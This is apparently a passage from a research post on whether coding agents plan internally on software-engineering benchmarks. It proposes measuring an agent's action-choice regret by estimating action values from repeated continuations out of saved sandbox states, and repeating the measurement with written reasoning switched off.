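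An agent that investigates for a while and then writes the correct patch in one edit appears to have planned. It may compare several fixes internally and discard the bad ones before acting, as an explicit search would. If so, adding search around the agent would improve its results little, because the agent would already be choosing the best fix.

The small gains on Verified fit this account, but they would also appear if the model did not look ahead at all. A poor selector keeps the gain small even when the attempts contain many correct patches, and a saturated benchmark leaves almost no room for improvement. A model that remembers the original fix would also produce a correct patch in a single edit. All of these are known to occur on SWE-bench, so a small gain is weak evidence for any one of them.

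The DeepSWE results are evidence against internal planning as the main explanation. Kimi K3 was capable of solving most of the tasks there that it failed in one attempt, and good planning would have made its attempts more consistent. The model may still look ahead a few steps, but an outside search can find many solutions that it misses, if there is a way to recognise a correct patch.

To separate the explanations, researchers could measure how good the model's own choices are, without any selector. They would save a state partway through an attempt and collect several possible next actions, some from the model under test and some from other models. From each action, the model would continue in a plain loop, perhaps 20 times, and sound hidden tests on new tasks would grade the patches. The share of successes estimates Q(s, a), the action value that a lookahead critic tries to predict. The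 quantity of interest is the regret at that state:

regret(s) = (the highest Q(s, a) among the actions) − (the average Q(s, a) of the actions the model itself would take).

If a model picks at random among three actions that lead to success 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, its regret, the gap between its average success rate and that of the best action, is about 17 points. A model that picks the best action nine times out of ten, and otherwise picks one of the other two at random, has a regret of 2.5 points. One-step lookahead could add at most 2.5 points to the second model's success rate, even with a perfect critic.

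If regret fell from one generation of models to the next on the same tasks, that would support the idea that models increasingly do the lookahead themselves. If regret stayed high while the measured gain from search was small, the problem would be the selector. Regret is also near zero in saturated states, where nearly every action succeeds or nearly every action fails, so the comparison should use only states where the outcome is still uncertain. The researchers would also need to pick the best action with one half of the runs and estimate its value with the other half, to avoid overestimating it.

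Testing four actions from one state, with 20 continuations each, would take 80 partial attempts. That is a lot of compute, but it is feasible now that sandboxes can restore a saved state in seconds or less. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would make a good first pair to test because they have nearly the same plain score but very different backtracking rates.

Low regret would show only that the model chooses well. The model could be comparing where each possible step would lead, or it could have learned from many similar repositories which step usually works. A first step toward telling these apart would be to repeat the measurement with the model's written reasoning switched off. If regret rose sharply, the model would be doing much of its planning in that text, where researchers can read it.
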